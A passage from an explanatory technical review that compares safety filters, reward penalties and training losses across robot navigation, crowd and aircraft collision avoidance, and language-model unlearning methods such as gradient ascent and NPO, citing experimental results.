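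This robot could change its velocity instantly. With inertia added and the same controllers, the potential field kept the robot safe at radii of 1 m and 2 m but made it oscillate widely. At 0.5 m, the robot stopped oscillating but came too close to an obstacle. With the filter, it never oscillated, but it was safe only at α values of 0.5 and 1, not at 2.

They then gave a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, a destination 5 m ahead and put different obstacles in its way: a pair of offset obstacles, one obstacle that half blocked the path, a 1 m doorway, a 0.7 m doorway and a wall with no way through. The filter had to keep the drone's centre 30 cm from everything, which left it a strip only 10 cm wide in the narrower doorway. They tuned the potential field, which used a more modern formula than Khatib's, but left the filter's α at 1.

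In simulation, the field made the drone oscillate only at the wall and the narrow doorway, and the drone could not pass either. The physical drone oscillated much more under the field and again failed to pass the narrow doorway. With the filter, the drone went through both doorways, came closer to obstacles than it did with the field, and stopped at the wall. When a pilot tried to fly the drone into obstacles, the filter prevented a crash. The results are good evidence that a filter needs less tuning, but they consist of individual paths, not success rates over repeated flights.

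### Filters can get stuck too

A filter can still leave the drone stuck at a wall, so it does not solve the problem of local minima. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analysed systems that would always reach their goal without a filter. Adding a filter can make these systems stop before they reach the goal, but only on the edge of the safe set, whereas a potential field can stop a robot well short of the obstacle. The filter's stopping points do not depend on α, so a designer cannot remove them by tuning it.

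For a robot in a plane with one obstacle of limited size, the number of points where the robot can get stuck is odd, so there is always at least one. If there are 2n − 1 of them, n are saddle points, which the robot reaches only from particular starting positions and leaves after a small disturbance. The other n − 1 are stable traps. A single round obstacle may therefore cause little trouble in practice, but a concave one can trap the robot permanently.

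Mestres and colleagues also found that a filter can make a system circle forever. In their three-dimensional example, the system circles on the surface of a ball at any α. In two dimensions, a large enough α prevents such loops. They also prove that for any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, there is a safe set for which every controller lets the system move away without limit from some starting points. This looks like fleeing, although nothing in the objective rewards distance. A large enough α prevents this unlimited movement if the edge of the safe set is bounded.

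### Brakes and the choice of α

These results favour a large α, but they assume that the motors can carry out any command from the filter. If the robot in the wall example can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs half a metre to stop from 1 m/s. With an α of 5, it starts to slow 0.2 m from the wall and hits it at about 0.77 m/s.

The robot can brake hard enough only if α times its top speed is no more than its maximum deceleration. With a top speed of 1 m/s, the largest usable α is 1, so the robot starts to slow 1 m away, twice its stopping distance. With a top speed of 2 m/s, the largest usable α is 0.5. At 0.5 m/s, that robot still starts to slow 1 m away, although it could stop in 12.5 cm. A constant α that is safe at high speed therefore causes unnecessary delay at low speed.

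Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that researchers often overlook this problem. Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which merely describes a collision-free region, from a valid one, for which the robot always has a physically possible action that satisfies the condition. Only a valid function guarantees safety, so assuming validity without checking it amounts to assuming that the robot is safe. Kim's extreme example is a robot that touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. The robot is still in the collision-free region because its clearance is zero, not negative, but no motor could keep it there.

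For a robot with maximum deceleration a, the exact limit on approach speed at distance h is √(2ah). At ten centimetres, with a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s², this limit is 0.45 m/s, while the linear rule with an α of 1 allows only 0.1 m/s. Engineers can compute the exact limit for simple systems, but for complicated ones they often choose a plausible function and tune it.

Kim tested how much the tuning matters on a simulated robot. The robot crossed a 10 m square with ten round obstacles and could accelerate at up to 5 m/s². The filter used a version of the condition for systems with inertia, which has two α values, and Kim set them equal. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision.

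| α | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

The filter also found no permitted action in up to 8% of trials. A simpler rule, which only required the robot to be clear of obstacles at the next prediction, led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. But both the filter and the simpler rule avoided every collision on a robot without inertia and on an arm that could set its joint speeds directly. Kim concludes that success on such systems reveals little about barrier functions, since these robots can stay safe by standing still. This criticism applies to Singletary and colleagues' two-obstacle example, but not to their flights. The zeros in the table do not prove safety, because 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%.

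Standing still is also not enough when the obstacle moves. If a person walks towards a stationary robot at 1.5 m/s and α is 1, the clearance shrinks faster than the condition allows once it is below 1.5 m. The filter then has to make the robot retreat, and for that it needs the person's speed as an input. Several people at once may leave the robot with no permitted velocity, which is one way freezing begins.

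### Caution that shrinks with data

A filter can also be too cautious because its designer is unsure how the robot moves. Suppose a sloping floor might push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.3 m/s, but in fact does not. A filter designed for the worst case subtracts 0.3 m/s from the permitted approach speed, so with an α of 1 the robot can come no closer than 30 cm to the wall.

*Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2024) presents a method that reduces this margin while the robot operates. The method compares the robot's actual movement with the movement its model predicts, and uses the difference to estimate the unknown quantities. It also calculates an upper bound on the estimate's error, and the filter allows for that bound instead of the original worst case. If the bound on the floor's push shrinks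 from 0.3 to 0.05 m/s around the correct value, the robot can come within 5 cm of the wall.

Gutierrez and Hoagg prove that the bound never grows, and that it shrinks to zero if the robot's movements keep supplying varied enough data. A robot that repeats one simple movement may therefore keep some of its extra margin. The proof assumes that the unknown quantities are constant and enter the model linearly, and that the robot measures its own state exactly. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and wheeled robot.

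### A filter or a reward?

Designers can also use a barrier function during training, either to correct the agent's actions or to penalize the actions it would have corrected. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) compared these uses on a simulated robot that moved at 0.2 m/s in a 1.5 m square arena. The agent controlled only the steering, except when the filter corrected its actions. It earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 10 for touching an obstacle, but touching an obstacle did not end the episode. The researchers trained ten agents with each method for 5 million steps.

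In experiments by Guerrier and colleagues, an ordinary learning agent scored close to zero and never learned to reach the goal. Agents with a filter that corrected dangerous actions approached the maximum score after about 1 million steps. But when the researchers removed the filter, the robot drove through the obstacle. The filter had kept the agent from experiencing the penalty for contact, so the agent estimated high future rewards even for positions inside the obstacle.

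Agents trained with the barrier as a reward term instead learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. This term penalized an agent near the obstacle for choosing a different action from the filter's. The printed formula lacks the minus sign that a penalty needs, so it is somewhat uncertain what reward the agents received. The best method applied a mixture of the agent's action and the filter's, and reduced the filter's share to zero by the end of training. Agents trained this way reached the goal and avoided the obstacle without a filter, and could drive out of the obstacle after a collision. The paths of a physical four-wheeled robot closely matched the simulated ones.

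Others had much better results with a barrier reward. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) penalized an agent by the amount its proposed velocity exceeded the approach limit, and added a bounded penalty for differing from the filter's correction. Unlike a local penalty, this reward is zero for a robot that stands still beside an obstacle. The team tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts of fixed obstacles. Kim ran a similar comparison with 20 moving obstacles and 500 episodes per method. The table gives success rates with and without a filter running after training.

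| Barrier's use in training | Fixed obstacles, no filter | Fixed obstacles, filter | Moving obstacles, no filter | Moving obstacles, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | Not tested | 80.6% | 89.2% |
| Reward only | 91.9% | Not tested | 84.4% | 90.2% |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reward and filter | 92.7% | 99.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

With fixed obstacles, the barrier reward alone raised success from 51.4% to 91.9%. One likely reason it helped here but failed for Guerrier and colleagues is that Yang and colleagues also rewarded each step towards the goal, while Guerrier and colleagues' agents earned nothing until they reached it. The filter-only policy again depended on its filter. When the filter was removed, the policy did worse than one trained with no barrier.

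Adding the filter to the reward during training made little difference to how the policy performed once the filter was removed. The results were 91.9% and 92.7%, a gap that chance could explain. The gap widened to 87.6% against 91.7% when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The filter also prevented collisions during training.

With moving obstacles, the filter improved success more than the reward did, but 9.8% of episodes still ended in a collision when Kim used both. Kim suggests that the limits for different obstacles can conflict when the robot's speed is bounded, and that a robot that updates its velocity only ten times a second cannot follow the continuous-time condition exactly.

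### What a filter has to know

A run-time filter needs a model of how each action changes the clearance and a measurement of that clearance at every step. Singletary and colleagues' drone carried a laser scanner that measured 1,080 distances at a time, plus a camera and software to track its position. Guerrier and colleagues assumed a known obstacle position, and in their physical tests a motion-capture system supplied the robot's position. If the sensor overstates clearance by ten centimetres, the filter can let the robot go ten centimetres into the harm set. The designer can subtract ten centimetres from every reading, but then the robot loses that much usable space whenever the reading is accurate.

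A reward needs the clearance only during training, when a simulator can supply it exactly. Hao's arm learned to keep a margin from pillars it never observed, and a filter could not have protected it from them. A reward that depends only on position also needs no model of the robot's motion. Yang and colleagues' reward needs one because it depends on how fast the robot approaches, but a simplified model was enough.

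They used this approach to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which then ran without a filter because noisy position estimates would have made one unreliable. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high. A policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on those stairs, but the stair training had also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on foot force, so the barrier terms may not explain all of the improvement. The robot climbed without seeing the ground, using only its sense of its own joints and movement, whereas a filter would have needed the position of the next step's edge every time the robot moved a foot.

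## What happens when there are many people or aircraft to avoid?

One person in the aisle usually leaves the warehouse robot room to pass, but ten people may not. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, introduced the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. Planners that freeze typically predict where each person will walk, then look for a path that avoids everyone's predicted path.

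### Why every path can look unsafe

Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose the robot's error in predicting a person's position grows by 30 cm for every second ahead. If two people are standing two metres apart, the areas they might occupy meet after 3.3 seconds, so a robot that plans five seconds ahead treats the gap between them as blocked, even though it is open now.

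According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knows everyone's exact trajectory can freeze if it does not expect people to cooperate. Suppose two people walk towards a robot with 1.2 m between them. The robot is 60 cm wide and must keep 40 cm from each person, so it needs 1.4 m. Each person would probably step aside by 10 cm if the robot came forward. But if the robot predicts only how they would walk without it there, it does not account for that step, so it stays where it is and gives them no reason to move.

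The required clearance strongly affects when this happens. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) defines a robot facing a row of stationary people as frozen, with no way forward, if each person stands less than twice the required clearance from the next. If people stood on a regular grid, every gap would close at one person per square metre for a clearance of 0.5 m, and at about half that density for 0.7 m. Real crowds are irregular, so some gaps close at lower densities and others stay open at higher ones.

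Their own method predicts where such a blockage will form and steers the robot around it early. They report over 80% less freezing in challenging scenes than with earlier methods. The method doesn't require people to cooperate, but it needs free space elsewhere.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested how much cooperation matters in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a wheeled robot completed 488 runs, each crossing six metres among people following no script. Their planner predicted the robot's and the people's movements jointly, so it could account for people making room. It performed about as well as a human operator using remote control at densities near one person per square metre. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per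 square metre. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety, which probably influenced the crowd, although the team tried to keep this the same for every planner.

Robots can be too cautious long before they stop. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites earlier work in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. The paper illustrates the cause with a robot and a pedestrian approaching a doorway from opposite sides. The doorway is wide enough for both, but a robot that predicts first and plans second expects the pedestrian to walk straight through the middle, so it dodges unnecessarily.

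Joint planning did not solve this by itself. When the robot assumed that the pedestrian would be as willing to deviate at the door as in open space, it predicted that the pedestrian would rush through the gap and planned to rush as well. The two passed smoothly only when the model allowed that willingness to change along the way. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that a wrong model of cooperation can make a robot too aggressive as well as too cautious.

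### When penalties add up

A learning agent has no rule that rejects unsafe paths, but local penalties can have the same effect if the designer sums them over everyone nearby. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.1(2 − d) points per step for each person within two metres, where d is the distance to that person in metres. Crossing the room takes 20 steps. If one person is a metre away on average, the penalty is 2 points and the robot gains 8 overall. With ten people at the same average distance, the penalty is 20 points and the robot loses 10 overall. Waiting by the door carries no penalty, so the best policy is to wait, even if the robot could cross without any risk of touching anyone.

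The sum can also be large yet give the robot little guidance on where to move. If the robot is directly between two people who stand two metres apart, a step away from one is a step towards the other, so the total penalty is 0.2 anywhere on the line between them. With people on all sides, the penalties add up but their slopes largely cancel. The term then mostly penalizes the robot for being in the crowd at all, which favours staying out over finding the best way through.

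A common reward for crowd navigation avoids the sum by charging only for the nearest person. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, use this version, where d is the smallest clearance during the latest step:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision | −0.25, and the episode ends |
| Clearance between 0 and 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
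| Reaching the goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The proximity penalty never exceeds 0.1 per step, however many people are nearby. It can still add up, because a robot in a crowd spends more of its trip close to somebody. At a clearance of 10 cm, the robot loses 0.05 per step, so the penalty for five such steps equals that for a collision, and the penalty for 20 equals the reward for reaching the goal. The only downside of waiting in a clear spot is reaching the goal later.

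Learned policies sometimes run out of time in crowds, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to freezing. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) tested SARL, an established learned method, in simulated crowds. It ran out of time in 0.2% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 3.2% with 10 and 15.8% with 15. With 20 pedestrians, timeouts fell to 11.6% but collisions rose to 18.4%.

They then let the robot beep to ask people to make room. The penalty for beeping increased the closer the nearest person was, to keep the robot from beeping its way through the crowd. With this option, timeouts never exceeded 0.4%. With 10 and 15 pedestrians, collisions were more frequent than under SARL (8.6% against 4.6%, and 11.8% against 6.4%), but with 20 they were half as frequent. The simulated pedestrians were programmed to react to the beep, but real ones may ignore it.

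### Scaling the penalty to the crowd

A designer can also keep the sum but reduce its weight as the crowd gets denser. In the warehouse example, dividing the sum by the number of people nearby would bring the penalty for crossing among ten people back to 2 points, so the robot would deliver. But it would also cut the penalty for approaching any one person to a tenth. Under the quadratic local penalty from the section on clearance, with a radius of 0.5 m and a weight of 1, dividing the weight by four is enough to reduce the best clearance from 37.5 cm to zero.

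Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested this kind of scaling in a simulated arena of three metres by three. They trained a robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it among up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. The penalty had a steep part for people very close to the robot and a gentler part for those a little further away. The table compares three versions of the reward, all with a penalty for collisions. It also includes ORCA, a geometric planner that chooses a collision-free velocity, assuming others will do their share of the avoiding. Safe success means reaching the goal without a collision, and each figure covers 500 episodes.

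| Pedestrians | No proximity term | Proximity term, unscaled | Proximity term, scaled down in crowds | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| 15 | 95.6% | 93.2% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| 17 | 92.6% | 91.6% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| 19 | 88.0% | 90.8% | 93.6% | 83.6% |
| 21 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 86.4% | 74.8% |

Within the training range, the proximity term made little difference. At 21 pedestrians, the unscaled term improved safe success by less than a point and the scaled one by almost seven. The five training runs behind each figure varied considerably, so the six-point advantage of scaling is less than twice its standard error. Scaling did reduce the standard deviation between runs, from 7.4 points to 2.5.

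This experiment doesn't directly test the warehouse argument, because Zhang and colleagues applied the penalties as potential-based shaping. In theory, the extra rewards from this kind of shaping cancel over an episode, so adding up penalties for many people should not make waiting more attractive. They do not claim that guarantee here, because the robot sees only part of the state. Scaling probably helped by making learning more stable, but they did not report how often the robot froze without scaling.

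They did measure freezing for the complete method and for ORCA, as the share of time steps in which the robot barely moved. It stayed below 1% for the learned policy at every density but increased with crowd density for ORCA. ORCA froze even though it knew everyone's exact position and velocity and assumed that they would cooperate. In a dense crowd, there may be no velocity that satisfies all its constraints. The learned policy had no such constraints. It reached the goal in over 98% of episodes at every density, so most of its failures at 21 pedestrians involved collisions rather than freezing.

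The robot's observations mattered far more than the proximity term. The policy received the positions of a fixed number of nearest pedestrians, sorted by distance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on that number, safe success at 21 pedestrians fell from 86.4% to 2.0%, because inputs that had been constant throughout training began to vary. When they kept the limit but removed the sorting, safe success fell to 14.8%.

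### Heavier penalties and wider zones

Zhu, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *EmoBipedNav*, trained a simulated version of the two-legged robot Digit to walk among people and fixed obstacles. The robot lost 0.1 reward for each step it spent inside anyone's discomfort zone. They applied this penalty only once per step, even if the robot was in several zones, to avoid making it too conservative. When they raised the penalty to 0.6, the robot entered the zones less often but took longer to reach its goal. They describe this result without giving the numbers. A penalty of 0.6 equals their collision penalty and exceeds the 0.5 reward for arriving, so one would expect a slower, more cautious robot.

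Zhu and colleagues' robot was supposed to stay out of a zone around each person, which extended 0.2 m from people who looked happy, 0.35 m from neutral ones and 0.5 m from those who looked angry, sad, fearful or surprised. They trained one policy with these distances and two with the same distance for everyone. Over 500 tests, they counted the steps on which each of the three policies came closer to someone than the emotion-dependent distances allowed.

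| Zone in training | Fixed obstacles | Happy people | Neutral people | Unhappy or surprised people | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m for everyone | 51 | 50 | 181 | 1,352 | 1,634 | 95.0% |
| By emotion | 213 | 56 | 166 | 1,198 | 1,633 | 94.0% |
| 0.5 m for everyone | 395 | 81 | 138 | 1,167 | 1,781 | 93.8% |

With the widest zones, the robot intruded 14% less on the people who wanted the most room. But it came too close to fixed obstacles almost eight times as often, and the total rose by 9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the wider zones took up space the robot would otherwise have used to stay clear of obstacles. In a confined area, moving farther from one thing often means moving closer to another. Success rates differed by at most six runs in 500, too few to draw a conclusion from.

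### Charging aircraft for alerts

Unnecessary avoidance is also a problem for aircraft, even though they have much more room than a robot in a cafeteria. A collision-avoidance system directs the aircraft or its pilot to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. Since 1991, US rules have required such a system, TCAS, on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats. Its planned replacement, ACAS X, is intended partly to reduce nuisance alerts, so its objective penalizes alerts as well as near misses.

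In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks with four such penalties. The penalty is 1 for a near miss and much smaller for each step on which the system orders a manoeuvre. The system is also penalized for reversing a manoeuvre, such as changing from a climb to a descent, and for ending an alert. Without the last penalty, it could avoid the reversal penalty by ending the alert to climb and ordering a descent a moment later.

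These penalties determine how much risk justifies an alert. With the original settings, the penalty was 0.01 for each step of an alert and 0.05 for ending it, so a 20-step alert had a total penalty of 0.25. Such an alert was worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a near miss by more than 25 percentage points. With the final settings, the total penalty for the same alert was 0.027, so the threshold fell to 2.7 points.

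They tried 147 combinations of penalties, trained three networks for each and tested them on 50,000 simulated encounters. The table shows the original settings, four of the best combinations and ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones. Each row gives the results for the best of the three networks, and the last column shows how much the three networks' alert rates differed.

| Alert cost per step | Reversal cost | Near misses | Alerts | Alert rates of the three networks |
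|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (original) | 0.05 | 1.34% | 15.0% | Not reported |
| 0.00072 | 0.085 | 0.71% | 19.1% | 17% to 19% |
| 0.0007 (chosen) | 0.087 | 0.61% | 21.7% | 19% to 27% |
| 0.0001 | 0.65 | 0.44% | 41.8% | 42% to 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.63 | 0.70% | 32.0% | 19% to 92% |
| ACAS Xu | – | 0.10% | 19.5% | – |

Lower alert costs generally went with more alerts and fewer near misses, as the break-even calculation predicts. However, the rows differ in several costs at once. The second and third rows have almost the same costs but differ by 0.1 points in near misses, so differences smaller than that mean little.

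When the penalty for alerting was close to zero, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Of three networks trained with identical penalties, one could alert in a fifth of encounters and another in nearly all of them. Even a small penalty for alerting is therefore useful, because it discourages alerts when there is no danger. So many networks alerted constantly that Cone and colleagues gave the alert rate 80% of the weight when scoring the candidates, and near misses only 5%.

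They suspect that the training encounters encouraged this. About 40% of those would have ended in a near miss if the system had done nothing, compared with about 1% (544) of the first 50,000 encounters in their test collection. A network trained on a much higher share of dangerous encounters than it is tested on may learn to treat harmless ones as dangerous. A higher alert cost can compensate for that bias, but it also suppresses alerts when the danger is real.

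For the final comparison, Cone and colleagues restored a function that looks ahead for conflicts, which they had switched off to save computing time.

| System | Near misses | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original costs | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network, chosen costs | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

The new costs reduced near misses by 61% and increased alerts by 35%, so the network mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. ACAS Xu had fewer near misses and fewer alerts than the tuned network by using decision tables computed from a model of the encounter. Restoring the look-ahead cut the tuned network's near misses by more than half and hardly changed its alert rate. Better information and a better solution to the same problem reduced both errors at once, but none of the 147 combinations of costs reduced both enough to match ACAS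 Xu.

### Keeping routine traffic apart

Separation controllers keep aircraft apart in ordinary traffic, acting earlier than collision-avoidance systems. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023), in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, trained one for air taxis over New York. It chooses an action every four seconds and receives a penalty of 1 for a near miss. A further penalty depends on the distance to the closest aircraft, falling from about 0.085 at 150 m to zero at 1,000 m. Changing speed adds a penalty of 0.001, and climbing or descending adds 0.01.

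A mistake in units can easily turn a local penalty such as −0.1 + 0.0001d into a bonus. The paper gives its distances in feet, but the formula reaches zero at the outer limit of 3,280 feet only if d is in metres. If a programmer entered d in feet, the controller would earn a reward whenever the closest aircraft was between 1,000 and 3,280 feet away, and nothing beyond that.

Every step also carries a penalty of 0.001, to discourage aircraft from slowing down or waiting in the air. This is a weak deterrent in heavy traffic, because the penalty for a minute of waiting is 0.015, the same as for a single step 850 m from another aircraft. The penalty for a climb is also small, equal to that for one step at 900 m. These penalties discourage pointless manoeuvres in empty sky, but the proximity penalty outweighs them near other aircraft.

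Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, instead reward an aircraft for flying close to its desired speed when no conflict is expected. During a conflict, that reward stops and penalties apply, up to 100 for a near miss. The aircraft can hover, so they could all wait for each other indefinitely. To prevent endless episodes, Aziz and Wei remove any aircraft that is more than 20 minutes late.

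They trained four kinds of network with this reward and tested each in 1,000 episodes per type of airspace.

| Network | Near misses per episode | Time within 10 knots of desired speed | Time too close to another aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.027 | 57.4% | 1,115 s |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 0.002 | 69.8% | 678 s |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 0.001 | 65.2% | 1,153 s |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 0.037 | 72.0% | 966 s |

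Among the transformers, the ones that kept closer to their desired speed had more near misses. Aziz and Wei suggest that the deepest network may have optimized too much for the speed reward. But with the same penalties and rewards, the one-layer transformer did better than the attention-only network on all three measures. A designer who saw only the attention-only network's results might have raised the speed reward to fix its slow flying, which would probably have caused more near misses.

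Traffic density limited all of them. In the training airspace, the one-layer transformer kept aircraft near their desired speed 84% of the time with up to five aircraft, but only 49% with more than ten. The total time that pairs of aircraft spent too close together rose from about two minutes per episode to over an hour. Some of the slow flying was presumably necessary, because these aircraft could only speed up or slow down. Letting them turn or climb might reduce both delays and conflicts, much as the beep gave Nishimura and Yonetani's robot an alternative to waiting.

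## What happens when a language model is pushed away from harmful text?

Most training teaches a language model to imitate text. Some methods instead train the model to make certain text less probable. Researchers developed many of these methods for unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of particular training text without retraining the model from scratch. That text might be private data, a copyrighted book or information that helps someone build a weapon. Researchers call it the forget set, and they call the text whose content the model should keep the retain set.

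### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives a training text. Gradient ascent instead raises −ln p on the forget set, the texts the model is meant to unlearn. If −ln p measures the distance from the unwanted text, gradient ascent is a distance bonus, because each extra unit of distance adds the same reward at every distance. The bonus is also unbounded, since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

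The effect on a single token shows why this is a problem. The network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For a token with probability p, ordinary training pushes the logit up with strength 1 − p, and gradient ascent pushes it down with the same strength. Ordinary training raises p, so its push weakens as the token becomes more likely and is only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Because gradient ascent lowers p, its push gets stronger, reaching 0.99 when p is 0.01 and staying close to 1 however improbable the token becomes.

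*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the outcome catastrophic collapse. If the push never weakens, it eventually damages the model's other knowledge, which depends on the same weights as the unwanted text, and the model writes gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps.

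Designers often train on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes this as a mixture with an adjustable weight, ranging from pure gradient ascent to ordinary training on the retain set. An equal mixture is a common baseline called gradient difference. According to the survey, it is also well documented that gradient ascent is sensitive to the learning rate.

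### A push that fades

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which replaces ln p with a loss that levels off. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The NPO loss is

(2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. To compare it with gradient ascent, write u for ln r, so that r^β = e^(βu). The slope of the loss with respect to u is

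2e^(βu)/(1 + e^(βu)) = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

The original probability is fixed, so u and ln p change by the same amount. Gradient ascent's loss has a slope of 1 in ln p, so NPO's gradient is gradient ascent's gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

| Current probability ÷ original probability (r) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.02 | Practically 0 |

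At both β = 1 and β = 0.1, the push starts out the same as in gradient ascent. When the text is a hundred times less probable than before, the push has almost gone at β = 1 but still has three-quarters of its strength at β = 0.1. Because r is the ratio for the whole text, it can become very small even when the probability of each token falls moderately. In an answer of 100 tokens, r reaches 10⁻²⁰ when the probability of each token falls by 37%.

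NPO is therefore a local penalty that fades gradually, and a smaller β widens the zone where it acts. As β approaches zero, the zone has no limit and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Suppose each training step lowers ln p by the weight in the formula. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered ln p by 1,000. NPO with β = 1 has lowered it by about 7.6, which makes the text about 2,000 times less probable. The next 9,000 steps of NPO lower it by only another 2.3. Zhang and colleagues proved the same logarithmic slowdown for their classifier.

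The researchers tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A model learns about all the authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Ideally, it would then behave as if it had never seen those authors, so the researchers trained a second model without them and used a statistical test to look for differences between the two. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

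Several methods passed when the model had to forget 1% of the authors. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues later got this combination to pass at 90% by giving the retain set more weight.

When gradient ascent was used to make a model forget 1% of the authors, the forgetting score peaked at the sixth training step and then collapsed, along with the model's general ability. The score fell even though the true answers kept getting less probable, because a model never trained on an author still writes a fluent guess and gives the true answer some small probability. Gradient ascent pushed the model well past that point and kept moving it away after more distance had stopped helping.

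### How these losses rank in later tests

NPO still damaged models. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025), using NPO to make a model forget 5% of the TOFU authors reduced its general utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. One likely cause was that NPO suppresses every word of an answer, including common words the model needs elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT to pick out the words that carried the unwanted facts and applied NPO only to those, but utility still fell by 74%.

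They suspected that the remaining damage came from the softmax function. A token's probability can fall because its own logit falls or because other tokens' logits rise, and the second disturbs the model's other predictions. Their loss has the same fading shape as NPO's but depends on how far the unwanted token's logit has fallen. A second term trains the model to keep the ordinary words in the same answer. A model trained with both terms forgot roughly as much as one trained with NPO and kept most of its utility.

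SimNPO, another variant, replaces r in the weight formula with the text's average probability per token and divides the result by the text's length. The push therefore depends on how probable the text is now, not on how probable it was before unlearning. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on ten measures, and SimNPO ranked first. They warn that the ranking procedure has limitations and that a model may fail to state a fact that its weights still encode.

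*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It found that multiple-choice questions, the usual test, do not fully show how much NPO and similar losses make a model over-forget, because the model can still pick the right option after it has lost the ability to write a good answer.

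Gradient ascent generally remains the most destructive option. In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that take both images and text, models trained with methods based on gradient ascent sometimes forgot the most but kept the least general ability, while NPO was relatively stable. Weighted gradient ascent, described in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), is an attempt to repair the method by adjusting the push according to the model's confidence in the text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) still compares NPO and SimNPO with other methods, scoring each separately on the text to forget, related harmless text and general text.

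### Where the probability goes

A model's probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that training takes from one answer has to go to others. Gradient ascent and NPO do not specify which answers gain it. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that much of it goes to whichever other answer was already the most probable. They call this the squeezing effect, because the remaining answers can lose probability at the same time.

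The effect follows from the softmax function. In the simplified model, a gradient ascent step of size s lowers the unwanted answer's logit by s(1 − p), where p is that answer's probability. The step also raises every other answer's logit by s times that answer's own probability, so the logit of the most probable alternative rises the most.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question: a stock reply (80% probability), a good answer (15%) and an unwanted answer (5%). With s = 1, the stock reply's logit rises by 0.8 and the good answer's by 0.15, while the unwanted answer's falls by 0.95. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

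| | Stock reply | Good answer | Unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After one step of either method | 90.2% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| After three steps of gradient ascent | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
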